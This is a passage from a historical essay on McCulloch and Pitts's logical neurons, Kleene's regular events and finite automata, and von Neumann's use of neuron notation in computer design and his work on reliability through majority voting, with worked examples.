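Let Nᵢ(t) be 1 if neuron i fires at time step t, and 0 if it does not. Let wᵢⱼ be the number of excitatory synapses that neuron j has on neuron i, and θᵢ the threshold of neuron i. In modern notation the rule is then:

"A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" divides time into discrete steps and treats the firing of a neuron at a given step as a proposition, which is true if the neuron fires and false if it doesn't. A neuron fires if the number of its excitatory synapses that were active at the previous step reached a fixed threshold and no neuron with an inhibitory synapse on it fired at that step.

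Each step is one synaptic delay, about half a millisecond. In the paper's diagrams, every neuron has a threshold of 2. Four small nets serve as building blocks for the rest, and neuron C is the output of each of the four.

| Net | Synapses on C | When C fires at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Two excitatory from A | A fired at t−1 |
| OR | Two excitatory from A, two excitatory from B | A or B fired at t−1 |
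| AND | One excitatory from A, one excitatory from B | A and B both fired at t−1 |
| A and not B | Two excitatory from A, one inhibitory from B | A fired at t−1 and B did not |

Exclusive OR, which is beyond any single neuron of this kind, takes two layers. Neuron D computes "A and not B", and neuron E computes "B and not A". Each then has two excitatory synapses on an output neuron F. If A fires alone at step 0, D fires at step 1 and F at step 2. If A and B fire together at step 0, A blocks E and B blocks D, so F stays silent. In symbols,

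F(t) = [A(t−2) and not B(t−2)] or [B(t−2) and not A(t−2)].

The same method works in general. McCulloch and Pitts describe a net without closed loops by writing down the condition for its output neuron to fire, then replacing each neuron in that condition with the condition for its firing one step earlier. Because the net has no loops, the replacements eventually end at the input neurons, leaving a logical formula about which inputs fired and when (Theorem I). They build a net from such a formula by working outwards from the innermost brackets, adding one of the four basic nets for each operation (Theorem II). This solves Pitts's reverse problem for networks described by logic.

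Kleene worked out how much time and how many synapses such nets need. Two input neurons have 2⁶ = 64 possible histories over three time steps. A net built by the truth-table recipe, with one neuron for each chosen history, can pick out any selection of them. The answer always arrives two steps after the history ends, however complicated the selection, but the neurons may need enormous numbers of synapses. Kleene reduced the number per neuron by adding layers. A neuron that receives a million excitatory endings can be replaced by a net in which no neuron receives more than a hundred, and this adds only two steps.

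### Why NOT needs a constantly active neuron

The fourth basic net computes "A and not B" because no neuron with a threshold above zero can compute "not B" alone. To do so, it would have to fire whenever B was silent, even if every other neuron was silent too. Under the firing rule it cannot, because no excitation would reach it.

Theorem III gives an exact test for whether a net without loops can compute a logical function. The function must be false when all its inputs are false, so the bottom line of its truth table must be F. Of the sixteen functions of two inputs, eight pass and eight fail. AND, OR and exclusive OR pass. NOT, "neither A nor B" and "A if and only if B" fail. Kleene gave the physical reason, which is that neurons in these nets can pass firing on but cannot start it.

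The constant excitation that a NOT gate needs must therefore come from another neuron, C, that fires at every step, so that "C and not B" amounts to "not B". C could be an input neuron that something in the environment constantly stimulates, or it could have two excitatory synapses on itself, so that each firing causes the next. A self-exciting neuron still needs something to start it, which the firing rule does not provide. Kleene also pointed out that a designer can do without C by letting the silence of an output neuron represent the result.

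A net that starts with all its neurons quiet has a related weakness, which Kleene illustrated with a joke. The navy of Tuvia orders robots that are to abandon ship if they smell no rat for three hours and then see land. The engineers switch them on in harbour during a ceremony, and moments later the robots all jump overboard. The relevant neurons are silent when a robot has just been switched on, as they are after three hours without a rat, so the sight of land has the same effect in both cases. One neuron already firing at the start would have prevented this.

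### The heat illusion

McCulloch and Pitts applied their method to one psychological effect. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat. If it stays longer, the person feels only cold. They assigned neuron 1 to the heat receptor, neuron 2 to the cold receptor, neuron 3 to the sensation of heat and neuron 4 to the sensation of cold, and required that

N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) or [N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2)]

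N₄(t) = N₂(t−2) and N₂(t−1).

The cold neuron fires after two successive impulses from the cold receptor. The heat neuron fires after an impulse from the heat receptor, or after an impulse from the cold receptor followed immediately by silence. Two intermediate neurons are enough to produce this behaviour. Neuron a repeats the cold receptor's activity one step later, and neuron b fires if a has just fired and the cold receptor has not.

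Suppose a brief touch fires the cold receptor only at step 1, a long touch fires it at steps 1, 2 and 3, and the heat receptor does not fire in either case. In the table, 1 means that the neuron fires.

| Step | Brief: cold receptor | Brief: cold neuron | Brief: heat neuron | Long: cold receptor | Long: cold neuron | Long: heat neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
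| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The brief touch produces heat and no cold, as it should. The long touch produces cold at steps 3 and 4, but then heat at step 6, because its last impulse, like the single impulse of a brief touch, is followed by silence and so meets the condition for heat. McCulloch and Pitts described the sensation of a long touch as "only of cold", so their published formula does not quite fit their description.

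Adding "and not N₂(t−4)" inside the square brackets fixes this by requiring silence before the impulse as well as after it. At step 6 of the long touch, the new condition fails because the receptor fired at step 2, so the heat neuron stays silent. The brief touch still produces heat at step 4. This change adds one neuron to the net, which is excited by a and inhibits b.

The heat net is hard to count as evidence about skin or brains. Theorem II guarantees a net for any behaviour over a fixed stretch of time that passes the truth-table test, so a net for this illusion was certain to exist. McCulloch and Pitts noted that different assumptions about the receptors would lead to different nets with the same result. They also chose the timing for simplicity, and in their net any touch longer than about a thousandth of a second counts as long. The burst of heat after a long touch is the only consequence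 they did not deliberately build in. It could have served as a prediction, but it contradicts their report of the sensation, and adding a neuron removes it. Piccinini judges that the theory as a whole did not offer testable predictions, which may be why most neurophysiologists ignored it.

McCulloch and Pitts concluded, more modestly, that what a person perceives depends on the wiring between the sense organs and the rest of the brain as well as on the world outside. The net illustrates this well.

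### Exchanging one kind of neuron for another

McCulloch and Pitts used four theorems to argue that their conclusions could be trusted even if their assumptions about neurons were false. Each theorem takes a more realistic property of neurons and shows that a net of their simple neurons can reproduce its effects, though perhaps a few steps later.

Theorem IV shows that inhibition that raises a neuron's threshold and inhibition that blocks it completely can replace each other. Suppose B or C alone can normally fire a neuron, but an impulse from A raises its threshold by one, so that it needs both. Neurons with blocking inhibition can do the same job. One fires if B or C fires, unless A blocks it. Another fires if B and C fire together, whatever A does. Either can fire a third neuron, which gives the right answer one step late. The reverse replacement is easier, because A can be given so many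 threshold-raising synapses that no amount of excitation can overcome them.

Theorem V deals with extinction, a temporary rise in a neuron's threshold after it fires. McCulloch had seen a larger-scale version of this at Yale in the 1930s, when he and the Dutch physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne stimulated the cerebral cortex twice, thirteen seconds apart, and found a much smaller response the second time. In the formal nets, chains of different lengths lead from a neuron back to itself and end in inhibitory synapses. After the neuron fires, the chains inhibit it at successive time steps, which has the same effect as a raised threshold that gradually recovers.

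A net can replace summation over time with summation over space (Theorem VI). For example, a neuron with a threshold of 2 may need to fire after two successive impulses from neuron A. A can connect to it both directly and through a relay neuron. The relay delays the first impulse so that it arrives together with the second, and the two add up to the threshold.

Theorem VII is the boldest, because it replaces learning. McCulloch and Pitts considered a synapse that has no effect at first, but begins to work once the neurons on both sides of it have fired together. Suppose that neuron F responds to food and always makes an output neuron fire, while neuron B responds to a bell and at first does not. After food and bell have occurred together, the bell alone should be enough. A net with fixed wiring can achieve this with one extra neuron, M:

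1. F has two synapses on the output neuron, so food alone fires it.
2. B and M have one synapse each on the output neuron, so neither can fire it alone but the two together can.
3. B and F have one synapse each on M, so M fires when bell and food first coincide.
4. M has two synapses on itself, so from then on it fires at every step.

The bell now fires the output neuron, although no synapse has changed. The "memory" is an impulse that keeps returning to the neuron that produced it.

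McCulloch and Pitts did not believe that animals learn this way. They wrote, "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation", and said that learning is an enduring change which survives sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma. If learning were only an impulse in a loop, anything that silenced M for a single step would erase what the net had learned. Kleene also doubted that nets of these neurons could account for all of memory, given estimates of how much information memory holds.

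The four theorems show that the logic holds despite some of the false assumptions. A net with relative inhibition or changing synapses has an equivalent net of simple neurons, so propositions can describe what it does. But this equivalence also makes the theory hard to test because, as Steno argued against Descartes, behaviour alone cannot reveal the mechanism. McCulloch and Pitts made the same point when they discussed psychiatry.

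Timing can sometimes distinguish between equivalent mechanisms, because they are equivalent only up to a delay. The paper gives an example in its opening pages. Physiologists had been able to explain inhibition without inhibitory synapses, by supposing that earlier activity tires out the intermediate neurons on which a signal depends. This explanation predicted the same behaviour in the animal as direct inhibition did, but experiments then showed that some inhibition takes less than a thousandth of a second. Each synapse takes more than half of that, which leaves no time for an intermediate neuron, so inhibition must act directly on the cell.

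### Nets with circles

McCulloch and Pitts used the term "net with circles" for a net with closed loops, now called a recurrent network. A net without circles cannot respond to an event after the signal has had time to cross its longest chain of neurons. Kleene showed that this would make such nets impractical for memory. A man who burns his hand on Monday would need one net to keep him from touching the stove on Tuesday and a partly different one on Wednesday. To act at age sixty on something that happened when he was ten, he would need a chain of more than a trillion neurons.

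A circle removes the limit, as three very small nets show. In each of them the neurons again have a threshold of 2.

- M has two excitatory synapses from A and two from itself. Once A fires, M fires forever after, so its firing means that A has fired at some time in the past.
- M has one excitatory synapse from A and one from itself, and is firing at the start. It continues only as long as A never misses a step, so its firing means that A has always fired.
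- Three neurons form a ring, each exciting the next with two synapses, and one of them fires at step 1. That neuron fires again at steps 4, 7, 10 and so on.

The ring also solves McCulloch's old puzzle. The impulse at step 1 is the ancestor of the impulse at step 4, which occurs in the same neuron at a different time, and not of itself. Pitts contributed modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, in which 1, 4, 7 and 10 belong together because each leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Aizawa (2012), in *Warren McCulloch's Turn to Cybernetics*, likewise credits Pitts with bringing mathematical clarity and rigour to McCulloch's ideas.

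By Theorem X, one can build a net for any condition made up of statements that something happened at some time, at every time, or every n steps. McCulloch and Pitts also tried to characterise everything that nets with circles can do, but this part of the paper is nearly unreadable. They admitted that lack of space had made the argument sketchy. Kleene thought he had found a counterexample to one of the formulas, a net whose output neuron fires only if two particular neurons were both active at the start. The formula seemed to require knowledge of only one of them. He gave up trying to decipher that part and started again on his own.

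### The remark about Turing machines

McCulloch and Pitts ended the mathematical part of the paper with a short passage about computation. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing had described an abstract machine with a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape, on which it can read, write and erase symbols one at a time. Mathematicians use this Turing machine to define what can be computed. McCulloch and Pitts made two claims about nets and Turing machines, which they called "easily shown" but did not prove. The first is that a net equipped with a tape, and with the means to read it and act on it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. The second is that a net with circles but no tape can compute only some of those numbers.

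Later writers have often reported that McCulloch and Pitts proved their nets to be universal, meaning able to compute anything a Turing machine can. As Piccinini explains, this is wrong, because they proved nothing on the subject and asserted the opposite about nets without a tape. McCulloch himself helped to spread the error. In a 1948 letter he claimed the paper showed that such nets "can compute any computable number", and in the 1960 lecture he said that he and Pitts had "proved, in substance, the equivalence of all general Turing machines", including living ones.

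A net needs a tape to match a Turing machine because its neurons alone can store only a limited count. Suppose the output neuron has to fire when one input has fired some number of times in a row and a second input has then fired exactly as many times. Each neuron is either firing or silent, so a net of m neurons has at most 2ᵐ different states. Among any 2ᵐ + 1 different numbers of first-input impulses, at least two must leave the net in the same state. The net will respond identically to both from then on, so it must give the wrong output for one of them. A Turing machine can avoid this error by keeping the count on its tape.

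The popular version has some merit. One passage that Piccinini criticises claims that a large enough net can perform any computation that a digital computer can. This is correct if it means an actual computer with a fixed amount of memory, because such a computer, like the net, has a finite number of states. It is wrong only about a machine whose memory can grow without limit, which nobody has built.

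### Kleene's theorem

Kleene worked out in the summer of 1951 what nets without a tape can do, and published the result in 1956. He defined an event as any property of the whole history of a net's inputs, such as "A has fired at least once". A net represents an event if one of its neurons fires, after a fixed delay, exactly when the event has occurred. He let the designer choose which neurons are active at the start.

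He then defined a class of events that he called regular, while inviting suggestions for a more descriptive name. They begin with events that occupy a fixed number of steps. From any events E and F already in the class one may form three more:

- E or F;
- one of them followed immediately by the other;
- any number of repetitions of E, including none, next to an occurrence of F.

As a small example, take the event "A has fired an odd number of times so far". Write 1 for a step at which A fires and 0 for a step at which it is silent. In modern notation a star means "repeated any number of times, including none", and the event is

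`0*1(0*10*1)*0*`

From left to right, the history may begin with silence, and then A fires once. Any number of blocks follow, each containing exactly two firings, and the history may end with more silence. The history 1, 0, 1, 1 fits because it has one firing followed by one block of two.

No net without circles can represent this event, because a firing in the distant past changes the answer as much as a recent one. If circles are allowed, two neurons, P and Q, are enough, each with a threshold of 2 and initially silent. Q has two excitatory synapses from A and inhibitory ones from P and from itself, so it fires if A has just fired and both P and Q were silent. P has two excitatory synapses from Q, two from itself, and an inhibitory one from A, so it fires if P or Q was active and A was silent.

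| Step | A | P | Q | Earlier firings of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

One or the other of the two neurons is active exactly when the number of earlier firings is odd. An output neuron with two excitatory synapses from each would then fire one step later. The circuit again computes exclusive OR, but it combines each new input with a running result rather than with a second input.

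Kleene proved that nets of McCulloch-Pitts neurons can represent all regular events and no others. He proved the same for finite automata, abstract machines with a fixed, finite number of states and therefore limited memory. Every net is a finite automaton, because it has finitely many states and its next state depends only on its present state and its inputs. More surprisingly, nets of two-valued neurons can represent every event that Kleene's automata can, even though each part of those automata could have any finite number of states.

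Finite automata became a standard subject in the theory of computation. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott name McCulloch and Pitts's nerve nets as one of the first definitions of finite automata. Rabin and Scott thought a finite automaton was closer to a physical machine than a Turing machine is, because it is restricted to finitely many states. Programmers still use Kleene's notation, now called regular expressions, to search for patterns in text.

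The theorem applies to every device with finitely many states that moves from one to the next in separate steps, whatever it is made of. If a brain were such a device, some net of McCulloch-Pitts neurons could match its responses, but so could many machines that contain nothing like a neuron. Kleene thought it implausible that any of the available models fitted real nerves exactly, and he concluded from his results only that "it could be this way". He also mentioned breathing, which a person can control deliberately through all-or-none impulses but which usually depends on the continuously varying level of carbon dioxide in the blood. He thought a net could imitate the effects of that level as closely as anyone liked, but that continuous control might still be the simplest and most efficient way for a body to regulate breathing.

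## From nerve nets to computer circuits and back, 1945 to 1958

In the spring of 1945 the Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann wrote a plan for an electronic computer called the EDVAC, and the only publication he cited in it was McCulloch and Pitts's paper. He was a consultant to a team led by J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering. The team was still building the ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer. Its successor, the EDVAC, would hold its instructions in the same electronic memory as its data, as nearly all computers have done since.

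According to History of Information's *Von Neumann Privately Circulates the First Theoretical Description of a Stored-Program Computer*, 24 people connected with the project received copies of von Neumann's plan, and he "patterned the machine to some degree after human thought processes". In the plan, he wrote a good deal about neurons but almost nothing about thought.

### Neurons in the EDVAC report

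Von Neumann (1945), in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, gave the machine an arithmetic unit, a control unit, a memory, an input and an output. He wrote that the first three correspond to the associative neurons of the human nervous system, which lie between the senses and the muscles, and the input and output to the sensory and motor neurons. But he had worked out the parts from the needs of calculation. The machine needs a memory, for example, to store instructions, tables of functions and the intermediate results of long problems. He drew no conclusions from the comparison.

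Von Neumann wrote that every digital computer contains relay-like elements with two or more distinct states. Such an element responds to a stimulus by sending out stimuli of the same kind. It has its own energy supply, so one incoming stimulus can produce several outgoing ones of equal strength. Wheels, telegraph relays and vacuum tubes can all work this way, and he pointed out that the neurons of higher animals do too. Like McCulloch and Pitts, he left out the complications of real neurons. This mattered less to him than to them, because he was not trying to explain a neuron and only needed units that vacuum tubes could imitate.

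Vacuum tubes were also his main reason for using binary numbers. A tube used as a switch either passes current or does not, and circuits with more than two stable states are disproportionately complicated, so two-valued digits suit tubes best. He added that neurons are all-or-none too and called it "satisfactory" that binary also suits them, but the design does not depend on the comparison with neurons.

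Neurons were most useful to von Neumann as a way of drawing circuits. Designing the arithmetic unit with real vacuum tubes would have forced him to settle many questions of radio engineering before deciding what the circuits should do. He therefore drew it with hypothetical units called E-elements, based on simplified neurons. Engineers would later replace each one with about two tubes.

An E-element fires by McCulloch and Pitts's rule, and a central clock marks the time steps for all the elements. In the EDVAC each step would last about a microsecond, in which an electrical pulse travels 300 metres, so von Neumann could ignore delays in the wires. He knew that the nervous system was different, since a signal can take longer to travel along an axon than to cross a synapse. McCulloch and Pitts's assumption that only synaptic delay matters was therefore truer of the EDVAC than of the brain.

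### A binary adder made of threshold units

Von Neumann's adder shows how the notation worked. It takes in two binary numbers one digit at a time, starting from the right. A pulse stands for 1 and the absence of a pulse for 0. At each step up to three pulses arrive, one from each number and one carried from the step before. Each pulse goes to all three elements, which have thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 and together count the pulses.

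- One pulse fires only the threshold-1 element. The sum digit should be 1, with nothing to carry.
- Two pulses fire the elements with thresholds 1 and 2. The sum digit should be 0, with 1 to carry.
- Three pulses fire all three elements. The sum digit should be 1, with 1 to carry.

The threshold-2 element supplies the carry. Its pulse returns to the inputs just as the next pair of digits arrives, which makes the adder a net with circles. The threshold-1 element excites a fourth element and the threshold-2 element inhibits it, so the fourth element supplies the sum digit when there is only one pulse. When there are three pulses, the fourth element does not fire, and the threshold-3 element sends a pulse straight to the output. The threshold-3 element has a double delay, so its pulse comes out at the same time as one from the fourth element would.

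Adding 7 (0111 in binary) to 3 (0011) uses all three cases.

| Step | Digit of 7 | Digit of 3 | Carried in | Elements that fire | Sum digit | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Thresholds 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Thresholds 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Thresholds 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Threshold 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum digits, read from the bottom row up, are 1010, which is binary for 10. Each digit comes out two time steps after the digits that produced it went in.

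### Logic design without neurons

Engineers could have designed this adder without McCulloch and Pitts's paper. Shannon's 1938 paper on switching circuits, based on his 1937 master's thesis, included a binary adder made of relays. He chose binary because it made the circuit much simpler.

Shannon's method was to write a formula for a circuit, simplify the formula by algebra, and build the simpler version. Suppose a lamp should light if switch A is closed, or if A is open and B is closed. A circuit built directly from this description needs three contacts, one each for "A", "not A" and "B". But "A or (not A and B)" is true in the same cases as "A or B", so two contacts are enough.

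Others reached similar results on their own, and none of them started from neurons. Akira Nakashima in Japan and Victor Shestakov in the Soviet Union developed algebras of switching circuits in the 1930s. George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories built a binary adder from relays in 1937, and Konrad Zuse had a binary computer running in Berlin by 1941. Even the self-exciting element that von Neumann used to store a single digit had an electronic equivalent, a two-tube circuit invented in 1918.

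Mauchly (1979), in *Amending the ENIAC Story*, gave the neurons no credit. He recalled that he and Eckert explained their plans to von Neumann in September 1944, on the first day von Neumann had clearance to see the ENIAC. They already intended to use a single memory for data and instructions, one arithmetic unit and central control. Von Neumann renamed the modules "organs" and replaced the tubes with hypothetical neurons, but in Mauchly's view "it was still the SAME logic".

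Mauchly was writing 35 years later and resented that only von Neumann's name was on the report, so he is not a neutral witness. Historians still disagree about how to divide the credit for the design. But other evidence suggests that engineering ideas went into the neuron diagrams. In May 1945 Herman Goldstine, who worked closely with von Neumann on the project, sent him a sketch of an adder that Eckert and Mauchly were patenting. Von Neumann drew a very similar adder in neuron notation for lectures he wrote later that year.

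One of von Neumann's main design principles also made the EDVAC less like a brain. Earlier designers had saved time by having their machines do many operations at once. He proposed that the EDVAC do them one at a time, which needed fewer tubes. Tubes were fast enough for this. A multiplication of 1,000 to 1,500 steps would take them 1 to 1.5 milliseconds, compared with at least 10 seconds for most relays.

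The neuron notation did make one real contribution by helping designers separate a computer's logic from its hardware. They could check that an adder gave the right answers before deciding what to build it from. Godfrey and Hendry, in *The Computer as von Neumann Planned It*, consider the EDVAC report the first substantial work since Charles Babbage's to make this separation clearly and to give the logic a formal notation. Turing explicitly based his own computer design on the report and drew his circuits in an adapted version of the notation.

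Its influence was otherwise limited. Godfrey and Hendry point out that the notation is missing from later reports by both the Moore School and von Neumann's group in Princeton. The Moore School's finished EDVAC also differed greatly from his plan, including in the length of its numbers and the form of its instructions. Calvin Mooers, who heard von Neumann explain the neuron notation to a Navy computer group in 1945, recalled that the group was not ready for it and would have found the language of electronics easier.

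*The problem of developing a computing machine* traces another route from logic to computers, through von Neumann's dealings with Turing. Von Neumann understood Turing's work, and when lecturing in 1945 he explained the universal machine, a Turing machine that can imitate any other when given a description of it. But he spent more than twice as long on neurons in the same lecture, and his detailed design papers of 1945 and 1946 do not mention Turing machines.

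Piccinini writes that von Neumann "co-opted" McCulloch and Pitts's technique for logic design. This is fair if it means that he used it to describe circuits. It would be wrong to conclude that computers have logic gates because of a theory of neurons. Nor did McCulloch and Pitts copy their neuron from a computer. *Warren and Walter*, a memoir by a friend who helped to draw the figures for the 1943 paper, recalls that neither of them knew about von Neumann's computer work at the time. This is easy to believe, since he had not yet seen the ENIAC. (The memoir's claim that they had not heard of Turing's paper either cannot be right, because they discuss Turing machines in their own.)

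Formal neurons and logic gates resemble each other mainly because Shannon applied propositional logic to switches, and McCulloch and Pitts applied it to nerve cells. Engineers would have built computers from two-valued parts in any case, so the resemblance between those parts and the all-or-none nerve impulse is real. But the logic that gates share with formal neurons is not evidence about the brain, because McCulloch and Pitts built it into their model.

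### Von Neumann's letter to Wiener

By 1946 von Neumann had begun to doubt that the comparison would explain much about the brain. In November he wrote a long letter to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had introduced him to the 1943 paper and later named cybernetics. He complained that they had chosen to study "the most complicated object under the sun". In his view, Turing, McCulloch and Pitts had proved that a suitable net of neurons could do anything that anyone could define exactly. He thought this had made the situation worse, because researchers could no longer infer an organism's mechanism from its behaviour, only from microscopic study of its cells.

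Existing methods were much too crude for this. Von Neumann compared using them to studying the ENIAC with no instrument smaller than about two feet across and no way of intervening more delicate than turning a fire hose on it or dropping cobblestones into its circuits. He suggested starting with viruses instead, which might be simple enough to understand completely.

### The Hixon lecture

In September 1948 von Neumann presented his comparison to brain researchers at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he treated neurons as black boxes with fixed responses and asked what one could build from them. He warned that this method can show that assumptions about neurons are convenient, but is a poor way to test whether they are true.

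He also conceded that the body is not purely digital. A digital machine represents a number by a string of digits, while an analogue machine represents it by the size of a physical quantity such as a voltage. Blood pressure control involves both kinds of process. Nerves signal the pressure in all-or-none impulses, and further impulses make muscles contract, but the contraction changes the pressure by a continuous physical process. Even a single neuron is partly analogue, because its responses below the firing threshold are graded.

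Von Neumann replied that the same is true of a vacuum tube, and that probably nothing is all-or-none under all conditions. He proposed to call an organ all-or-none if it behaves that way under the conditions in which it normally works. This definition is sensible, but he admitted that it depends on what the organ appears to be intended for. An engineer can say what a vacuum tube is for. McCulloch, who was in the audience, said he envied von Neumann for having a blueprint of his machines. He said psychiatrists had to deal with "an alien, or enemy's, machine" without knowing exactly what it was supposed to do. Von Neumann called the all-or-none neuron a working hypothesis and did not claim that his lecture had confirmed it.

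The comparison was most informative where the brain differed from the machine. A nerve that signals pressure fires more often as the pressure rises, perhaps 71 times a second at a lower pressure and 125 times at a higher one, rather than sending the digits of a number. Von Neumann called this the counting method. Sending a number of about a million this way takes about a million impulses, whereas 20 binary digits would be enough. But one missing impulse changes the count by only one in a million, while a mistake in the first of the 20 digits changes the number by more than half a million. He suggested that the nervous system gives up efficiency for safety, and he knew of no living thing that used the digit method. This conclusion depended on recordings from nerves, like those Adrian made, and could not have come from the computer's design.

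His comparison of sizes was less successful. The ENIAC had about 20,000 switching parts, and he put the number of neurons in the central nervous system at around 10 billion. A vacuum tube was a few thousand times faster than a neuron but took up about a billion times as much space. He explained the difference in volume by the distance over which each device controls a current. He took this to be about a millimetre in a tube and about a thousandth of a millimetre in the membrane of a nerve cell. A ratio of 1,000 in length gives a ratio of a billion in volume, but the match was a coincidence, because electron microscopes later showed that the membrane is about a hundred times thinner than he thought.

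Von Neumann praised McCulloch and Pitts's theorems and took them to mean that a finite net can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. This is slightly too strong, because a net has a fixed amount of memory, as he noted himself in 1952. He also explained why the result might not help with the brain. It is easy to describe how an eye could recognise a triangle with straight sides. One can add triangles with curved or incomplete sides, or with only shading to mark the inside, but the list keeps growing and it becomes unclear what belongs on it. Triangles are also a tiny fraction of the shapes that people recognise as alike. The simplest full description of this ability might be the wiring of the visual brain itself.

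The physiologist Ralph Gerard asked what limits this placed on the theory. Von Neumann answered that a net drawn up from a complete description of human behaviour might be too big to fit into the universe. The real problem, he said, was to find one that fits inside a skull, runs on the body's energy supply and can develop under the control of its genes. The anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó objected that he could remember the lecture but the automaton could not. Von Neumann agreed that switching organs can form a memory, but said there were strong signs that nature does not make memories that way.

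### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Brains usually keep working when some of their parts fail, but computers in the 1940s did not. *The Stability of Biological Systems* recounts that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. One possible answer is a margin of safety. If each input to an AND gate has two synapses, one input supplies 2 units of excitation and both supply 4, so the gate works equally well with a threshold of 3 or 4.

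Neurons that fire when they should not, or fail to fire when they should, are a harder problem. At the Hixon Symposium von Neumann gave an example of how voting can help. A machine that makes one error in every 10¹⁰ operations would make about 100 errors on a problem that needs 10¹² operations, so it would be useless. Three such machines could instead be connected so that they compare results after every operation and continue with the majority's answer. This system would fail only if two machines erred at once. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of this is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ per operation and 3 × 10⁻⁸ for the whole problem, or about one in 33 million.

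This calculation assumes that the machines err independently and that the comparison never fails. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) allowed the voting components to fail too. He warned that his "neurons" only superficially resembled animal neurons, and that he could just as well have called them relays. One of his basic units was the majority organ, which has three inputs and fires if at least two of them are active.

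Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the organ itself malfunctions with probability ε. At least two inputs are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so the output is wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the organ malfunctions once in 200 operations and each input is wrong 10% of the time, the output is wrong about 3.3% of the time. A second round of voting reduces this to 0.8%, and further rounds bring it close to 0.5%. The error rate can't fall below that, because the last organ can itself malfunction. If the organs malfunction more than one time in six, repeated voting brings the error rate close to 50%.

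Von Neumann credited discussions in 1951 with the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann. Gell-Mann recalled in a Web of Stories interview that they had been trying to prove the more ambitious claim that voting could make a reliable computer from units that were right only slightly more than half the time. Three-input majority organs cannot do this if they are equally unreliable.

To get below the limit set by the last voter, von Neumann replaced every line in the network with a bundle of lines carrying the same message. In one version, a bundle means 1 if at least 93% of its lines are active and 0 if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a failure. After every operation, each organ in a layer of majority organs takes three lines at random from the bundle and outputs the majority value. This pushes the proportion of active lines back towards 0 or 100%. If organs malfunction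 once in 200 operations, the chance of failure is about 2.7% for a bundle of 1,000 lines, 4 in a million for 5,000, and 1.6 in 10 billion for 10,000. Shannon (1958) used the same malfunction rate to explain the method in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*.

Von Neumann also applied his calculations to the human nervous system, assuming 10 trillion basic units, each active ten times a second, and allowing one serious error in 10,000 years. Each line would then have to be replaced by a bundle of about 28,000 lines. McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because he still had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Von Neumann had proved that a system can be far more reliable than its parts, but he had no evidence that brains achieve their reliability with such bundles.

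### *The Computer and the Brain*

Von Neumann was preparing a series of lectures for Yale University when he became too ill to continue. He died in February 1957, and Yale published the unfinished text the next year as *The Computer and the Brain*.

He now estimated that artificial components were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons, while neurons were 100 million to a billion times smaller. In the same space and time, neurons could therefore perform roughly 10,000 times as many actions. He inferred that a brain, with many slow parts, should do as much as possible at once, and that a computer, with fewer but faster parts, should do things one after another. A method that suits one may not suit the other, because some calculations have steps that depend on earlier results.

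The difference in precision seemed to him even more important. Users rarely needed answers to ten decimal places, but computers worked to ten or more because small errors build up in a long calculation. At the Hixon Symposium he had explained that random rounding errors grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so over 100 million multiplications they grow about 10,000 times. A nerve that represents a number by its rate of firing is accurate to only two or three decimal places. By the same rule, an error of 1% per step would reach 10% after a hundred steps. A brain that calculated with firing rates could not do calculations as long as those computers do.

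Von Neumann concluded that the nervous system must rely less on arithmetic and more on logic than a computer does, and that its logic and mathematics probably differ from ours. He argued that languages such as Greek and Sanskrit are products of history rather than logical necessities, and that the same may be true of mathematics. When people do mathematics, they may be using a "secondary language" built on the one the nervous system uses. Von Neumann had designed circuits with McCulloch and Pitts's two-valued logic, but he no longer expected the brain to use it in the form logicians write it.

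The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued in 1990 that the brain is powerful because it works in parallel and its neurons give analogue responses. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) finds that von Neumann had earlier acknowledged the analogue features but made no strong claim that they explain why the brain performs better than expected.

Von Neumann's argument from precision also has a gap. Many neurons may encode the same quantity, and averaging 10,000 independent signals would make the result a hundred times more precise than any one of them, so the low precision of a single nerve fibre does not show that the whole brain must calculate imprecisely. He himself suspected that firing rates did not carry all the information, and that the nervous system might also use statistical relations between the impulses in different fibres. Physiologists could look for such relations only by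 recording from several neurons at once.

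## Cybernetic machines used as theories of animals, 1943 to the 1960s

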